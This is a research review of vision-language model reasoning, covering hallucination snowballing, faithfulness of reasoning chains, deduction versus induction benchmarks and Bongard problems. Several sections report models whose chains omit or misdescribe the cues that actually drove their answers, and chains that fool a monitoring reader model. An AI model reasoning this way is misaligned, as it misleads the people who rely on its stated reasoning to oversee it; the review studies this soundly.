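A better test keeps the image and question the same, changes only the text before the answer, and checks whether the answer changes. Zhong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Mitigating the Multimodal Hallucination Snowballing in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran this test on conversations, before reasoning models became common. They had noticed that LLaVA-1.5, mPLUG-Owl2 and GPT-4V often repeated a hallucination from their own description when asked a follow-up question about it. Even on questions the models could answer correctly without the earlier conversation, more than 59 per cent of their answers matched the hallucination. The researchers called this *multimodal hallucination snowballing*.

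To measure how often a false description leads a model to a wrong answer, researchers built 4,973 conversations. In each one, ChatGPT wrote a false description of a photograph, and the researchers presented it as the tested model's own earlier reply. The model then had to answer a question about the false detail. The flip rate is the share of questions, among those the model answered correctly without the description, for which it gave the planted wrong answer with the description.

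| Model | Correct without the description | Correct with it | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 71.2% | 15.0% | 78.2% |
| CogVLM | 75.2% | 2.6% | 93.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 77.9% | 20.0% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4V | 60.5% | 52.0% | 23.3% |

The false description must have caused most of these extra errors, since the image and the question stayed the same. GPT-4V did much better than the others and sometimes corrected the description in its reply. All of these models are old, and the table's results come from prompts that asked for a single word or phrase. Without that request, the smallest drop among the open models was 20 points instead of 31.

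In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) put the error in the reasoning chain itself rather than in a full description from an earlier turn. They tested five reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mostly on questions about counting and spatial relations. They wrote the opening of the chain to favour a randomly chosen wrong option, then let the model continue. Accuracy fell substantially, and adding "But I think" after the false opening recovered much of the loss. At least in these models, a false start in the chain does cause wrong answers.

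The models differed in how far they followed the false opening. In Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, the probability of the correct option fell almost to zero, while in SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial it stayed fairly high. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether a model's original confidence in the correct option predicted which answers would survive. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen surviving answer had a higher original probability than a randomly chosen lost one, so 0.5 would mean no predictive value. It was 0.95 for SpaceR but only 0.64 for Vision-R1 and 0.61 for VLAA-Thinker. SpaceR mostly kept the answers it had been confident in, while confidence made little difference in the other two models.

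Four commercial models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less accuracy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most robust. However, outsiders can't write the start of these models' reasoning, so Zhao and colleagues had to use the prompt to instruct them to start from the false reasoning. A model may reject a user's instruction more readily than its own apparent reasoning.

False written reasoning can make a model's answers worse even where its normal reasoning does little to improve them. Replacing the five open models' reasoning with an uninformative line changed accuracy by less than 2.5 points in 23 of 25 comparisons.

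The chain contributes more on harder problems. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) cut chains off at successive points and had the model answer from what was left. With Qwen3-VL models trained to reason, accuracy on MathVerse, a set of maths problems with diagrams, rose steadily as they kept more of the chain. Versions with ordinary instruction training improved very little, and on the easier ScienceQA most models were already accurate after a few steps. Across the 18 open models, the final answer was often the most probable option before the chain began or within its first few steps. When that answer is wrong, the chain mostly reinforces an error the model had already made.

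### Reasoning or just the stated answer?

Most chains of reasoning name an answer, so if replacing the chain changes the model's answer, the model may simply have copied the new one. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tries to rule this out for models that navigate through physical space. It first shows that substituting a chain changes the decision, then describes a second test that reverses only the direction in the chain's conclusion and leaves the chain plausible. The second test can show whether the model follows the conclusion, but not whether the reasoning before it matters.

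In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) separated errors in the written reasoning from errors in the answer. They showed 50 photographs with recoloured objects to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, along with cues that endorsed a wrong option, and then placed different texts before the answer.

| Text before the answer | Correct answers out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| The chain the model wrote with the cues present | 3 |
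| The chain it wrote without the cues | 30 |
| Only the answer it gave without the cues | 38 |
| The chain it wrote without the cues, with the answer removed | 1 |

The rise from 3 to 30 is not strong evidence that better reasoning produces better answers, because naming the answer without any reasoning worked even better, and the reasoning without the answer barely helped. However, the reasoning that remained after the answer was removed was mostly generic strategy, so a chain full of specific observations might have helped more.

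*Be Faithful When Response* (2026) uses a finer test. It removes one unit of reasoning at a time from a chain that led to a correct answer, and counts how many removals make the answer wrong. The test can miss statements that matter. If a chain gives the time on a clock twice, removing either mention may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on the time.

### Two kinds of faithfulness

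Written reasoning can be visually faithful (what it says about the image is true), causally faithful (it correctly reports what determined the answer), both, or neither. The table illustrates each case with the station clock, which reads 3:40, after the punctual 3:30 train has left.

| Visual faithfulness | Causal faithfulness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The chain puts the time at 3:40 and concludes that the train has gone. The model would have answered differently if the clock had read 3:20. |
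| Yes | No | The chain is the same, word for word, but the model answered "gone" because the user had written "I think we've missed it". |
| No | Yes | The chain puts the time at 3:50, and the model concludes from this that the train has gone. The answer is right. |
| No | No | The user wrote "I think we're in time". The chain puts the time at 3:20 to match, doesn't mention the remark, and concludes that the train hasn't left. |

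The first two chains are identical, so even the most careful reader couldn't tell them apart.

The last chain also shows why researchers need more than one test of causal faithfulness. The user's remark may have led the model to misread the clock, and the misreading may then have led to the answer. If so, changing the time in the chain would change the answer, and the chain would pass an editing test even though it doesn't mention the remark that caused the misreading. To detect such omissions, researchers add a cue, confirm that it changes the answer, and check whether the chain mentions it.

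Visual faithfulness is easier to test, since it only requires comparing the text with the image. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, had Claude 4 Sonnet pick out the sentences in each chain that describe the image and judge whether they were true:

unfaithful perception rate = false sentences about the image ÷ all sentences about the image

On MMVP, a perception benchmark, this rate was 8.4 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model ThinkLite-VL, but only 35.0 per cent of its answers were correct. Some of the wrong answers must have followed chains in which the judge found nothing false, unless the chains averaged about eight or more sentences about the image. This may not conflict with the result that clean chains give clean answers, because CHAIR counts only invented objects and an answer can be wrong in other ways.

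Uppaal and colleagues also had the model rewrite the false sentences and continue from there. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the errors, the unfaithful rate fell to 1.7 per cent and accuracy rose to 39.7. When Qwen2.5-VL-72B found them, the rate fell to 2.1 per cent but accuracy dropped to 32.0. More truthful chains therefore don't reliably produce better answers. *MIRA* (2026), which trains models to correct misleading descriptions, reports one way this can happen. Some models revised their reading of the image but continued with reasoning based on the old one.

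Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" in another sense, for whether the chain's conclusion matches the answer. When they planted a false opening, many correct answers came after chains that concluded the opposite. The models whose accuracy held up best had the most mismatches, even with no false opening. In their own training runs, reinforcement learning also raised accuracy while making mismatches more common. If the answer follows the chain, it repeats the chain's mistakes, but if it can differ from the chain, the chain is a poor guide to the answer. The commercial models did better on both accuracy and consistency, so this trade-off may not be inevitable.

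### Cues that chains leave out

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, took 100 questions that ask which of two boxed objects is closer to the camera. They prepared two versions of each question, one with a cue that favours the right answer and one with the same cue favouring the wrong answer. The textual cues were a written hint, asterisks around an option and the order of the options. The visual ones were a hint printed on the image, a thicker box around one object and the objects' left-right positions. The effect of a cue is

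accuracy gap = accuracy when the cue favours the right answer − accuracy when it favours the wrong one

For cues with a statistically significant gap, the analysis covered the questions that the model answered correctly with the helpful cue and incorrectly with the misleading one. GPT-4.1 then classified each reasoning chain by whether it relied on the cue, mentioned but discarded it, or never mentioned it.

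Models without reinforcement learning, including Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, almost never acknowledged relying on a cue, however strongly it affected them. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning chains made no clear difference. The models trained with reinforcement learning (QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and o4-mini) acknowledged cues much more often, but mainly the written hints and asterisks. They hardly ever mentioned the thickness of a box or the position of an object. These rates can be based on very few chains, since a 20-point gap on 100 questions may leave only 20 to classify. The researchers had no direct access to the chains of Gemini and o4-mini, and may have missed some acknowledgements.

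Two further tests used cues already in photographs. When models classified birds as water or land birds, they often acknowledged relying on the background. When they classified celebrities' hair as blond or not, they never acknowledged relying on gender, although many chains mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models acknowledge a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. If so, chains are least informative about the influences users would most want to know.

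Omissions also occur without a deliberate hint. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes one object from an image and measures how much the answer probabilities shift. In eight open models, chains of thought sometimes left out an object whose removal caused a large shift and mentioned one whose removal had little effect. Explanations written after the answer matched these shifts better than chains written before it. This is surprising, because only the earlier chains could have influenced the answer.

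A model can also mention a cue and still follow it. Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons and marked the image to favour a wrong option. The model chose that option in 44 of 50 cases, and in 40 of these its chain mentioned no cue. It had correctly identified one octagon as purple without the marks, but with them its chain described the octagon as red. When the researchers added a written hint for the same wrong option, the model chose it 49 times, but only 6 chains mentioned no cue. The chains disclosed a cue more often, while the answers became slightly less accurate. In 35 of the 49 cases, the chain mentioned the written hint but not the marks.

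Smaller tests on three commercial models from 2026 used written and visual cues together. The table covers only questions that each model answered correctly without cues.

| Model | Task | Chose the endorsed wrong option | Of these, mentioned no cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 22 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Polygons | 12 of 34 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Recoloured photographs | 0 of 48 | n/a |
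| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Art style and visual similarity | 19 of 21 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Polygons | 15 of 36 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Recoloured photographs | 2 of 49 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Polygons | 20 of 42 | 0 |

The samples are too small to rank the models, but silent errors clearly still occur. In both models tested on all three tasks, the cues had almost no effect on answers about the colour of an object in a photograph, but they did sway answers about artistic style and visual similarity, where the right answer is presumably less obvious.

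### Judging an answer by its chain

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tested how much a reader can learn from a model's chain of thought, using another model as the reader. They chose MathVerse problems printed entirely inside the image and added a misleading hint as text, such as a claim that a Stanford professor had given B as the answer. The first reader was told that there might be a hint and judged whether it had influenced the tested model. The second judged only whether the tested model had relied mainly on the text or on the image.

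The first reader did better with chains from Qwen3-VL reasoning models, which mention hints more often, than with the shorter chains from Qwen2.5-VL. The second reader did better with Qwen2.5-VL because its short chains often visibly contradicted the image. The reasoning models worked the hint into a long, coherent argument, which the second reader tended to accept as genuine visual reasoning. In a limited check, GPT-5.4-mini did no better as the second reader.

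A person reading a reasoning chain usually doesn't know what might have misled the model. Fluency and detail are poor reasons to trust the chain, especially since models can write equally detailed chains about images they never received. A false statement about something the answer depends on is a good reason to doubt the answer, although it may still be right. A contradiction between the chain and the answer is also a good reason for doubt. In one case from Balasubramanian and colleagues, a chain described a refrigerator as farther away than a door and then concluded that the refrigerator was closer. Such reversals were more common when a cue favoured the wrong answer, but visual cues produced fewer of them.

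Asking the model to disclose its influences doesn't correct its answers. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL to give visual evidence and acknowledge any cues on 40 polygon questions, it stopped making silent errors but still chose the endorsed wrong option 39 times, the same number as before.

A more informative test is to ask the question again in a new conversation, without the earlier description or any suggestion of the answer, and with the options reordered. If the answer changes, the image alone did not determine it, but a model that gives the same answer may still be relying on its language prior.

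## Do multimodal models favour deduction over induction?

Ke and colleagues' survey of step-by-step visual reasoning lists a bias toward deduction among the field's main problems. They say most current systems rely mainly on deduction, which assumes that the initial premises are correct, so a noisy or biased reading of the image can lead to a false conclusion. In their example, a system notes that an object has four legs and a backrest and concludes that it is a chair, although it is a sculpture.

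They don't support this with a measurement, and they give no source for the statement that most systems rely on deduction. They cite two reviews for the danger of false premises. One, from 1999, covers psychological research on how people deduce. The other appears to be the survey by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Exploring the Reasoning Abilities of Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs)*, which says in its definition of deduction that logical steps from wrong premises may lead to wrong conclusions.

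The sculpture is also an odd example. It has four legs and a backrest, so the system perceived it correctly. The false premise is the rule that anything with those features is a chair. The inference could equally be abduction: chairs have four legs and a backrest, this object has them too, so it is probably a chair. Yet Ke and colleagues recommend abduction as one of the alternatives to deduction.

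### Three readings of the claim

The claim that models favour deduction could mean that developers build systems to deduce, that models score higher on deductive questions than on inductive ones, or that models choose to deduce when induction would work.

An example shows how the last of these differs from the others. Suppose a model gets four photographs of a café, taken at noon from Monday to Thursday, all with the shutters down, and has to predict whether the café will be open at noon on Friday. The photographs suggest that it won't. A model that answers yes because cafés serve lunch has reasoned from a general rule and ignored the pattern in the photographs. It might do this even if it could describe the pattern correctly when asked.

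The claim about design is true of at least part of the field. In many of the systems that Ke and colleagues survey, a language model breaks a question into steps, which a program or vision tool then carries out. *From Efficiency to Adaptivity* (2025), a survey of reasoning in language models, calls a process deductive if each step follows logically from the input and the earlier steps. It says language models approximate this with reasoning chains whose steps can be checked. But a chain can also contain an inductive step, such as "all six shapes came out blue, so the box paints everything blue". Showing that most systems rely on deduction would require classifying them by the inferences they make, and Ke and colleagues classify them by architecture.

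### Scores by type of question

The second reading is easier to test, because MME-Reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues published in May 2025, gives a separate score for each type of inference. These are the results for ten of the 31 models:

| Model | Deduction | Induction | Abduction | Deduction minus induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 64.0% | 51.7% | 62.8% | +12.3 |
| Seed1.5-VL, thinking | 64.5% | 52.3% | 60.8% | +12.2 |
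| o4-mini | 60.6% | 51.4% | 59.0% | +9.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.7% | 38.7% | 26.1% | −3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 34.7% | 27.9% | −5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 39.0% | 32.3% | 29.9% | +6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40.5% | 27.5% | 29.6% | +13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.4% | 27.5% | 20.9% | +3.9 |
| InternVL3-78B | 35.1% | 33.8% | 27.1% | +1.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 27.4% | 30.5% | 19.9% | −3.1 |

Deduction beat induction in 25 of the 31 models. The exceptions were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and three open models.

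Yuan and colleagues put more emphasis on abduction, which they call a major bottleneck. That fits the results for the 20 open models, which on average scored about 10 points lower on abduction than on deduction, but only 4 points lower on induction. But the 11 commercial models averaged the same on induction and abduction, about 5 points below deduction. In the three best models as of early 2025, induction was the weakest type by 8 to 11 points, so abduction is mainly a problem for the weaker models.

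Many of the individual gaps could be due to chance. With roughly 400 questions of each type, a model equally good at two types could easily score 6 points higher on one. GPT-4o's lead on induction is therefore weak evidence that it is better at induction. The count of 25 out of 31 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because every model answered the same questions. If the deductive ones happened to be easier, most models would do better on them.

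### Are the types equally hard?

Yuan and colleagues balanced the number of questions across the three types, but that doesn't make the types equally hard. A deductive question can include its rule as text, as theirs do for puzzles such as Number Bridges. In an inductive question, the solver has to find the rule in the picture, which also takes more perception. Guessing could also affect the comparison, because 58.5 per cent of all the questions are multiple-choice, while the rest need a written answer or a full solution such as a completed sudoku. Lucky guesses would raise scores less on a type with fewer multiple-choice questions. Human scores for each type would help to separate the difficulty of the questions from the weaknesses of the models.

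Comparing models with each other avoids part of this problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-32B had almost the same overall score (33.3 and 33.2 per cent), but Qwen scored 13 points higher on deduction than on induction, while Claude scored 3 points lower. Both answered the same questions, so the difficulty of the questions alone can't explain this difference. Some vision-language models, but not all, seem to be better at deduction relative to their general ability.

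### Thinking and reinforcement learning

MME-Reasoning includes several models in two versions, so one can check whether training a model to reason at length makes it more deductive. The table shows how much the score on each type of question rose or fell, in points.

| Model | Compared with | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL, thinking | same model without thinking | +9.6 | +7.3 | +19.8 |
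| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | same model without thinking | −1.1 | −2.5 | +5.6 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | Kimi-VL-A3B | +7.4 | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +3.0 | +2.4 | +2.0 |
| MM-Eureka-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +1.3 | +1.2 | +1.7 |
| Vision-R1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −4.0 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| R1-Onevision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −3.7 | −2.7 | −6.3 |
| MM-Eureka-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | −7.6 | +3.0 | −1.5 |
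| VL-Rethinker-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | +3.7 | +2.0 |

In the first three rows, thinking helped deduction more than induction, or harmed it less. The largest gain was in abduction, where Seed1.5-VL improved by almost 20 points and nearly closed the gap to deduction. Its gap between deduction and induction grew slightly.

The other six models used reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this method doesn't always work, since most of the 7-billion-parameter models did worse than their base model. There is also no sign that it made the models favour deduction more. Induction held up better than deduction in four of the six comparisons, and in the other two they changed by almost the same amount, though most of these changes are small enough to be noise.

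### Finding a rule and applying it

All of these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer results broken down by reasoning type are hard to find. *InternVL3.5* (2025), a technical report on a family of open models, gives scores of 70.0 for GPT-5 and 73.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on LogicVista, another test of logical reasoning with images, but doesn't break them down by type.

The best evidence on models from 2026 comes from *Enhancing Multimodal In-Context Learning via Inductive-Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They used puzzles from MM-IQ, each of which follows a hidden rule, and wrote down the correct rule for 200 of them. Three language models then read each tested model's reasoning chain and voted on whether it had found that rule. The first two columns below show their results without worked examples in the prompt, and the last two are calculated from their figures.

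| Model | Found the rule | Correct answer | Correct answer after finding the rule | Share of correct answers with a wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.3% | 61.2% | 97% | 30% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 24.9% | 37.6% | 82% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.1% | 34.4% | 78% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.9% | 42.0% | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.4% | 26.4% | 92% | 85% |

These models were much better at applying rules than at finding them. GPT-5.4 found fewer than a quarter of the rules, but when it found one, it usually got the answer right. This comparison is fairer than MME-Reasoning's because both steps belong to the same puzzle.

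It still overstates the difference somewhat. The puzzles whose rules the models found were probably the easier ones, which are also easier to finish. The judges saw chains that ended in an answer, and a correct answer may have made them more lenient about a vaguely stated rule. One of the judges appears to have been Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the best of the tested models. It is unclear how many replies the percentages are based on, since a single run on 200 puzzles could only give percentages that are multiples of 0.5.

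The models could also have missed some of the rules because they misread shapes. The same could happen in tests such as PuzzleVQA and Bongard problems, which ask for a rule that fits a set of pictures.

### The opposite result in text

Text-only experiments avoid misread images, and one of them found the reverse of what Ke and colleagues claim. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Inductive or Deductive?* that language models are remarkably good at induction and comparatively poor at deduction.

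One of their tasks was addition in different number bases. For deduction, they told the model the base and asked for a sum. For induction, they withheld the base and gave eight worked sums, such as 76 + 76 = 174. One sum can be enough to work out the base. In the right-hand column, 6 + 6 makes twelve but the digit written is 4, so the carry must be worth eight. The next column confirms this, because 7 + 7 + 1 makes fifteen, which is one eight with seven left over.

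In Cheng and colleagues' method, SolverLearner, the model writes a Python program for the rule it has found, and a Python interpreter runs the program. This keeps errors in applying the rule out of the inductive score.

| Model and condition | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, told the base | 60.0% | 69.7% | 99.9% | 55.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4, told the base, with examples | 57.6% | 71.7% | 86.0% | 54.0% | 86.2% |
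| GPT-4, examples only | 25.5% | 26.8% | 54.5% | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4, examples only, Python does the sums | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, told the base | 71.0% | 18.5% | 99.6% | 33.4% | 86.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples only, Python does the sums | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.5% | 100% |

GPT-4 always found the base but often made mistakes when using it. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave the older GPT-3.5 a correct program and asked it to work out the results itself. Its accuracy was 39.8 per cent in base 8 and 15.2 per cent in base 11.

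But GPT-4's perfect induction depended on writing a program. The second and third rows of the table use the same number of examples and differ only in whether the prompt gives the base. Without the base, accuracy in base 8 fell from 57.6 to 25.5 per cent, and it fell even in ordinary base 10. The two rows would be about equal if GPT-4 had worked out the base from the examples each time, so GPT-4 had trouble finding the rule when it had to answer directly.

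The result also doesn't hold for Claude 3 Sonnet, which Cheng and colleagues tested to see whether their conclusion applied more widely. In bases 8, 9 and 11, the model did better when they told it the base than when it had to write a program from examples. Most of the SolverLearner scores are exactly 0 or 100 per cent, which suggests that each score depends on a single program, so one bad program could account for a zero.

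Some of the low deductive scores reflect incomplete instructions more than poor deduction. In a second task, the model had to give the coordinates of furniture in a square room from descriptions such as "the chair is to the east". GPT-4 scored 11.9 per cent in the ordinary layout with north at the top. The prompt gave the size of the room but did not explain that the furniture stands against the walls or that the coordinates start in a corner, and no solver could have deduced these conventions from it. GPT-4 scored 100 per cent when it was given eight examples that showed them.

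### How the text and image tasks differ

The arithmetic task makes induction much easier than a picture puzzle does. The examples are exact text, so there is nothing to misread. The prompt identifies the unknown as a number base, so the model only has to find one number. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the task would be overwhelmingly complex without this restriction. In a picture puzzle, the rule might concern colour, number, position, rotation or a combination of these, and the solver usually isn't told which.

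Their tasks make deduction harder by using unfamiliar rules, such as base-11 arithmetic, to prevent the model from relying on memory, whereas MME-Reasoning uses knowledge up to school level. GPT-4 scored 99.9 per cent in base 10 but 55.1 per cent in base 11, which suggests that familiarity with the rule matters a great deal. The two sets of results are compatible, because models may apply rules well only when the rules are familiar, and may find rules well when the kind of rule is known in advance.

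Other text-only studies are inconclusive. In *Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested three early models, text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and Bard, on fifteen datasets and found that the models did best at deduction and mostly struggled with induction. Cheng and colleagues object that studies like this one use different datasets for each type of reasoning, so the datasets may differ in difficulty. The same objection applies to MME-Reasoning.

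*ARCHE* (2025), which has models reconstruct the reasoning behind a text, found only small differences between deduction and induction. Gemini 2.5 Pro in thinking mode got 56.9 per cent of the deductive steps right and 55.5 per cent of the inductive ones, a gap of 1.4 points compared with 12 on images. The direction of the difference can also change with the test, as GPT-4o did better on deduction here (63.4 against 59.3 per cent) but better on induction on MME-Reasoning.

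Researchers also disagree about what counts as induction. In *An Incomplete Loop*, Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024) had models read examples and describe the task in words, which is close to what Cheng and colleagues call induction. Liu and colleagues call this abduction, and use "induction" for answering directly from examples. "Models are bad at induction" can therefore refer to different abilities in different papers.

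### Do models choose to deduce?

No one seems to have tested the third reading directly. A suitable test would use questions like the one about the café, where a general rule and the pattern in the images lead to different answers. It would also need to check that the model can state the pattern when asked, because a model that can't detect the pattern can't be favouring the rule over it. The altered images of five-legged dogs come close to such a test, since models answered "four" from general knowledge about dogs. But a model could also give that answer because it strongly associates dogs with the number four, without deducing anything.

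The study of MM-IQ puzzles offers some indirect evidence. Wang and colleagues gave the models up to three similar puzzles as worked examples and told them to refer to these when reasoning. In most failures, the models barely mentioned the examples in their reasoning. On ordinary questions about photographs, three examples raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 83.8 to 88.5 per cent. On the full set of MM-IQ test puzzles, its accuracy fell from 37.4 to 35.7 per cent, and that of the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B from 32.3 to 27.2.

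Wang and colleagues infer that the models rely on what they learned in training instead of the examples. However, with examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro improved by about 4 points on the puzzles and Claude 4.6 Sonnet by about 3, so at least some models appear to have used them. Wang and colleagues selected the examples by similarity and found that they didn't always help. Two puzzles can look alike but follow different rules, and then it is sensible to ignore the example. Ignoring it also doesn't make the model's reasoning deductive, because the puzzle still requires induction.

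Other researchers have studied which reasoning strategies models choose, but not whether they choose deduction or induction. *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (2024), by Mondorf and Plank, classified the strategies that models used on logic problems. Nearly all the models made suppositions and traced their consequences more often than people, who did so about 21 per cent of the time. Researchers could use the same method on problems that allow both deduction and induction to see whether models prefer deduction.

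A test of this kind would need several wordings of each question. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) looked at whether text models reason in a straight line or go back and revise. In models trained on other models' reasoning, this depended more on irrelevant features of the wording than on the structure of the problem, and the first few words of the reasoning chain largely determined which way the model reasoned. If the choice between deduction and induction also depends on such features, a model could seem to favour deduction under one phrasing and induction under another.

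### Possible causes

Yuan and colleagues suggest that models do well at deduction because it is common in their training data. Xu and colleagues similarly suggest that induction may be rarer in training text. Neither group counted examples of each type. The explanation is plausible, and the contrast between base 10 and base 11 shows how much familiarity can matter. But both tasks are deductive, so the contrast shows the effect of frequent exposure to a particular rule, which may be quite different from the effect of exposure to a lot of deduction. The data explanation also has to account for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was presumably trained on plenty of deductive text but showed no advantage in deduction.

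Another proposed cause is the reward used in training. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly aims to improve deduction. A deductive problem has a definite answer that a program can check, whereas in an inductive problem several rules may fit the same examples. Developers can still train models on inductive puzzles with a fixed set of options and one accepted answer, but the reward then doesn't depend on whether the model found the rule. On the MM-IQ puzzles, 48 per cent of GPT-5.4's correct answers came with a wrong rule, and they would have earned such a reward anyway.

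The MME-Reasoning results don't show the effect this explanation predicts. Yuan and colleagues describe MM-Eureka as trained on geometry, which is mostly deductive. The 7-billion-parameter version gained about as much on induction as on deduction, and the 32-billion-parameter version improved on induction but lost 7.6 points on deduction. Rewards may still have shaped the commercial models, whose training data are not public.

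Yuan and colleagues also point out that abduction tends to have a larger space of possibilities. For example, in the checkmate problems the model has to try many moves and check whether the king can escape each one. On one such problem o4-mini wrote 24,600 tokens, and some models repeated the same line of thought as many as seven times. Thinking mode gives a model room for this kind of search, which fits Seed1.5-VL's large improvement in abduction.

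Search could also be a problem in induction, and GPT-4's success with number bases suggests that narrowing the possibilities helps. But thinking mode raised Seed1.5-VL's induction score by only 7 points, and the other two models with thinking versions got slightly worse. One possible reason is that a model can check a chess move against known rules, but can check a proposed rule for a picture puzzle only against the picture. If the model has misread one of the shapes, the correct rule will seem to fail, and further search will lead the model away from it. Giving models accurate text descriptions of the same puzzles could test this. If induction improved much more than deduction, perception would be the more likely cause.

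### When valid deduction starts from a misreading

The danger that Ke and colleagues describe is real even if models have no preference for deduction. Suppose a diagram shows a triangle with angles labelled 48° and 62°, and a model reads the 48° as 43°. It correctly subtracts both readings from 180° and gets 75° for the third angle instead of 70°. It then subtracts 75° from 180° and gets an exterior angle of 105° instead of 110°. Both results are wrong only because of the misreading, so someone who checked the logic without looking at the diagram would find no error.

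The more premises a model has to read, the more likely it is to get at least one wrong. If it reads each of five premises correctly 90 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵ = 0.59). To get all five right 90 per cent of the time, it would have to read each one correctly about 98 per cent of the time.

Errors in reading a real image are unlikely to be independent, since a blurred diagram makes every label harder to read. The chance that all five premises are right must lie between 50 per cent, if no two errors ever happened together, and 90 per cent, if they all did. A false premise also doesn't always make the answer wrong, as the misread station clock showed.

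Induction can be less sensitive to misreading because a misread example will conflict with the others. In the puzzle with the box and six shapes, suppose the model has a 90 per cent chance of reading each shape correctly both before and after the box, again independently. It reads all six correctly only 53 per cent of the time, but at least four correctly 98 per cent of the time. A model that accepts a rule fitting four of the six pairs would usually have enough good evidence. It then has to read a seventh shape to apply the rule, which lowers the 98 per cent figure to 89 per cent.

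This advantage disappears if the errors are systematic. A model that misidentifies every star as a hexagon will find a rule about hexagons, and each new example will seem to confirm it. The model must also discard examples that don't fit the rule, which is risky when an exception is real.

Deduction can expose a misreading as well as spread it. If the diagram also labels the third angle as 70°, a model that has read 43°, 62° and 70° can add them up and get 175°. The angles of a triangle add up to 180°, so at least one of the labels should be rechecked.

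## How well do models find a visual rule from examples, and what helps?

In most tests with images, vision-language models are better at applying a rule than at finding one, but they may miss some rules only because they misread the pictures. Researchers can distinguish misreading from a failure to generalise by giving the model part of the solution, such as a correct description of the examples or the rule itself, and measuring how much it improves.

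### Twelve drawings and one difference

Much of this research uses Bongard problems, which Mikhail Bongard published in 1970. Each problem has six simple black-and-white drawings on the left and six on the right. The solver has to state in words a feature that every drawing on one side has and no drawing on the other side has. In problem 8, each drawing on the left has a shape, of any kind, near the right edge of its frame, and each drawing on the right has one near the left edge.

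Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2025), in *Bongard in Wonderland*, gave the 100 original problems to eight models from 2024 and early 2025. Several models failed problem 8 in every attempt, proposing rules about distorted shapes, symmetry or curved lines. The researchers also let the models choose the rule from a list of all 100 solutions or a list of ten. The table shows how many problems six of the models solved, averaged over three runs.

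| Model | Stated the rule | Chose it from 100 | Chose it from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 7 | 6 | 37 |

The scores for ten options are high partly because a model can eliminate many rules without understanding the right one. If none of the drawings contains a triangle, every rule about triangles is wrong. GPT-4o did no better with the list of 100 rules than without it, so failing to think of the right rule does not fully explain its failures.

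People find these problems hard too. Among 20 volunteers who attempted 99 of the problems, the best solved 68 and the average was about 47. People and models often failed on different problems. For example, o1 failed on 31 problems that most volunteers solved, and it solved 16 that most volunteers did not. Each model solved fewer than a quarter of the problems about spatial relations, while the best volunteers solved over 60 per cent. But o1 did better than the average volunteer on problems about geometric concepts such as convexity, perhaps because it has learned the vocabulary.

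### Misreading or failing to generalise

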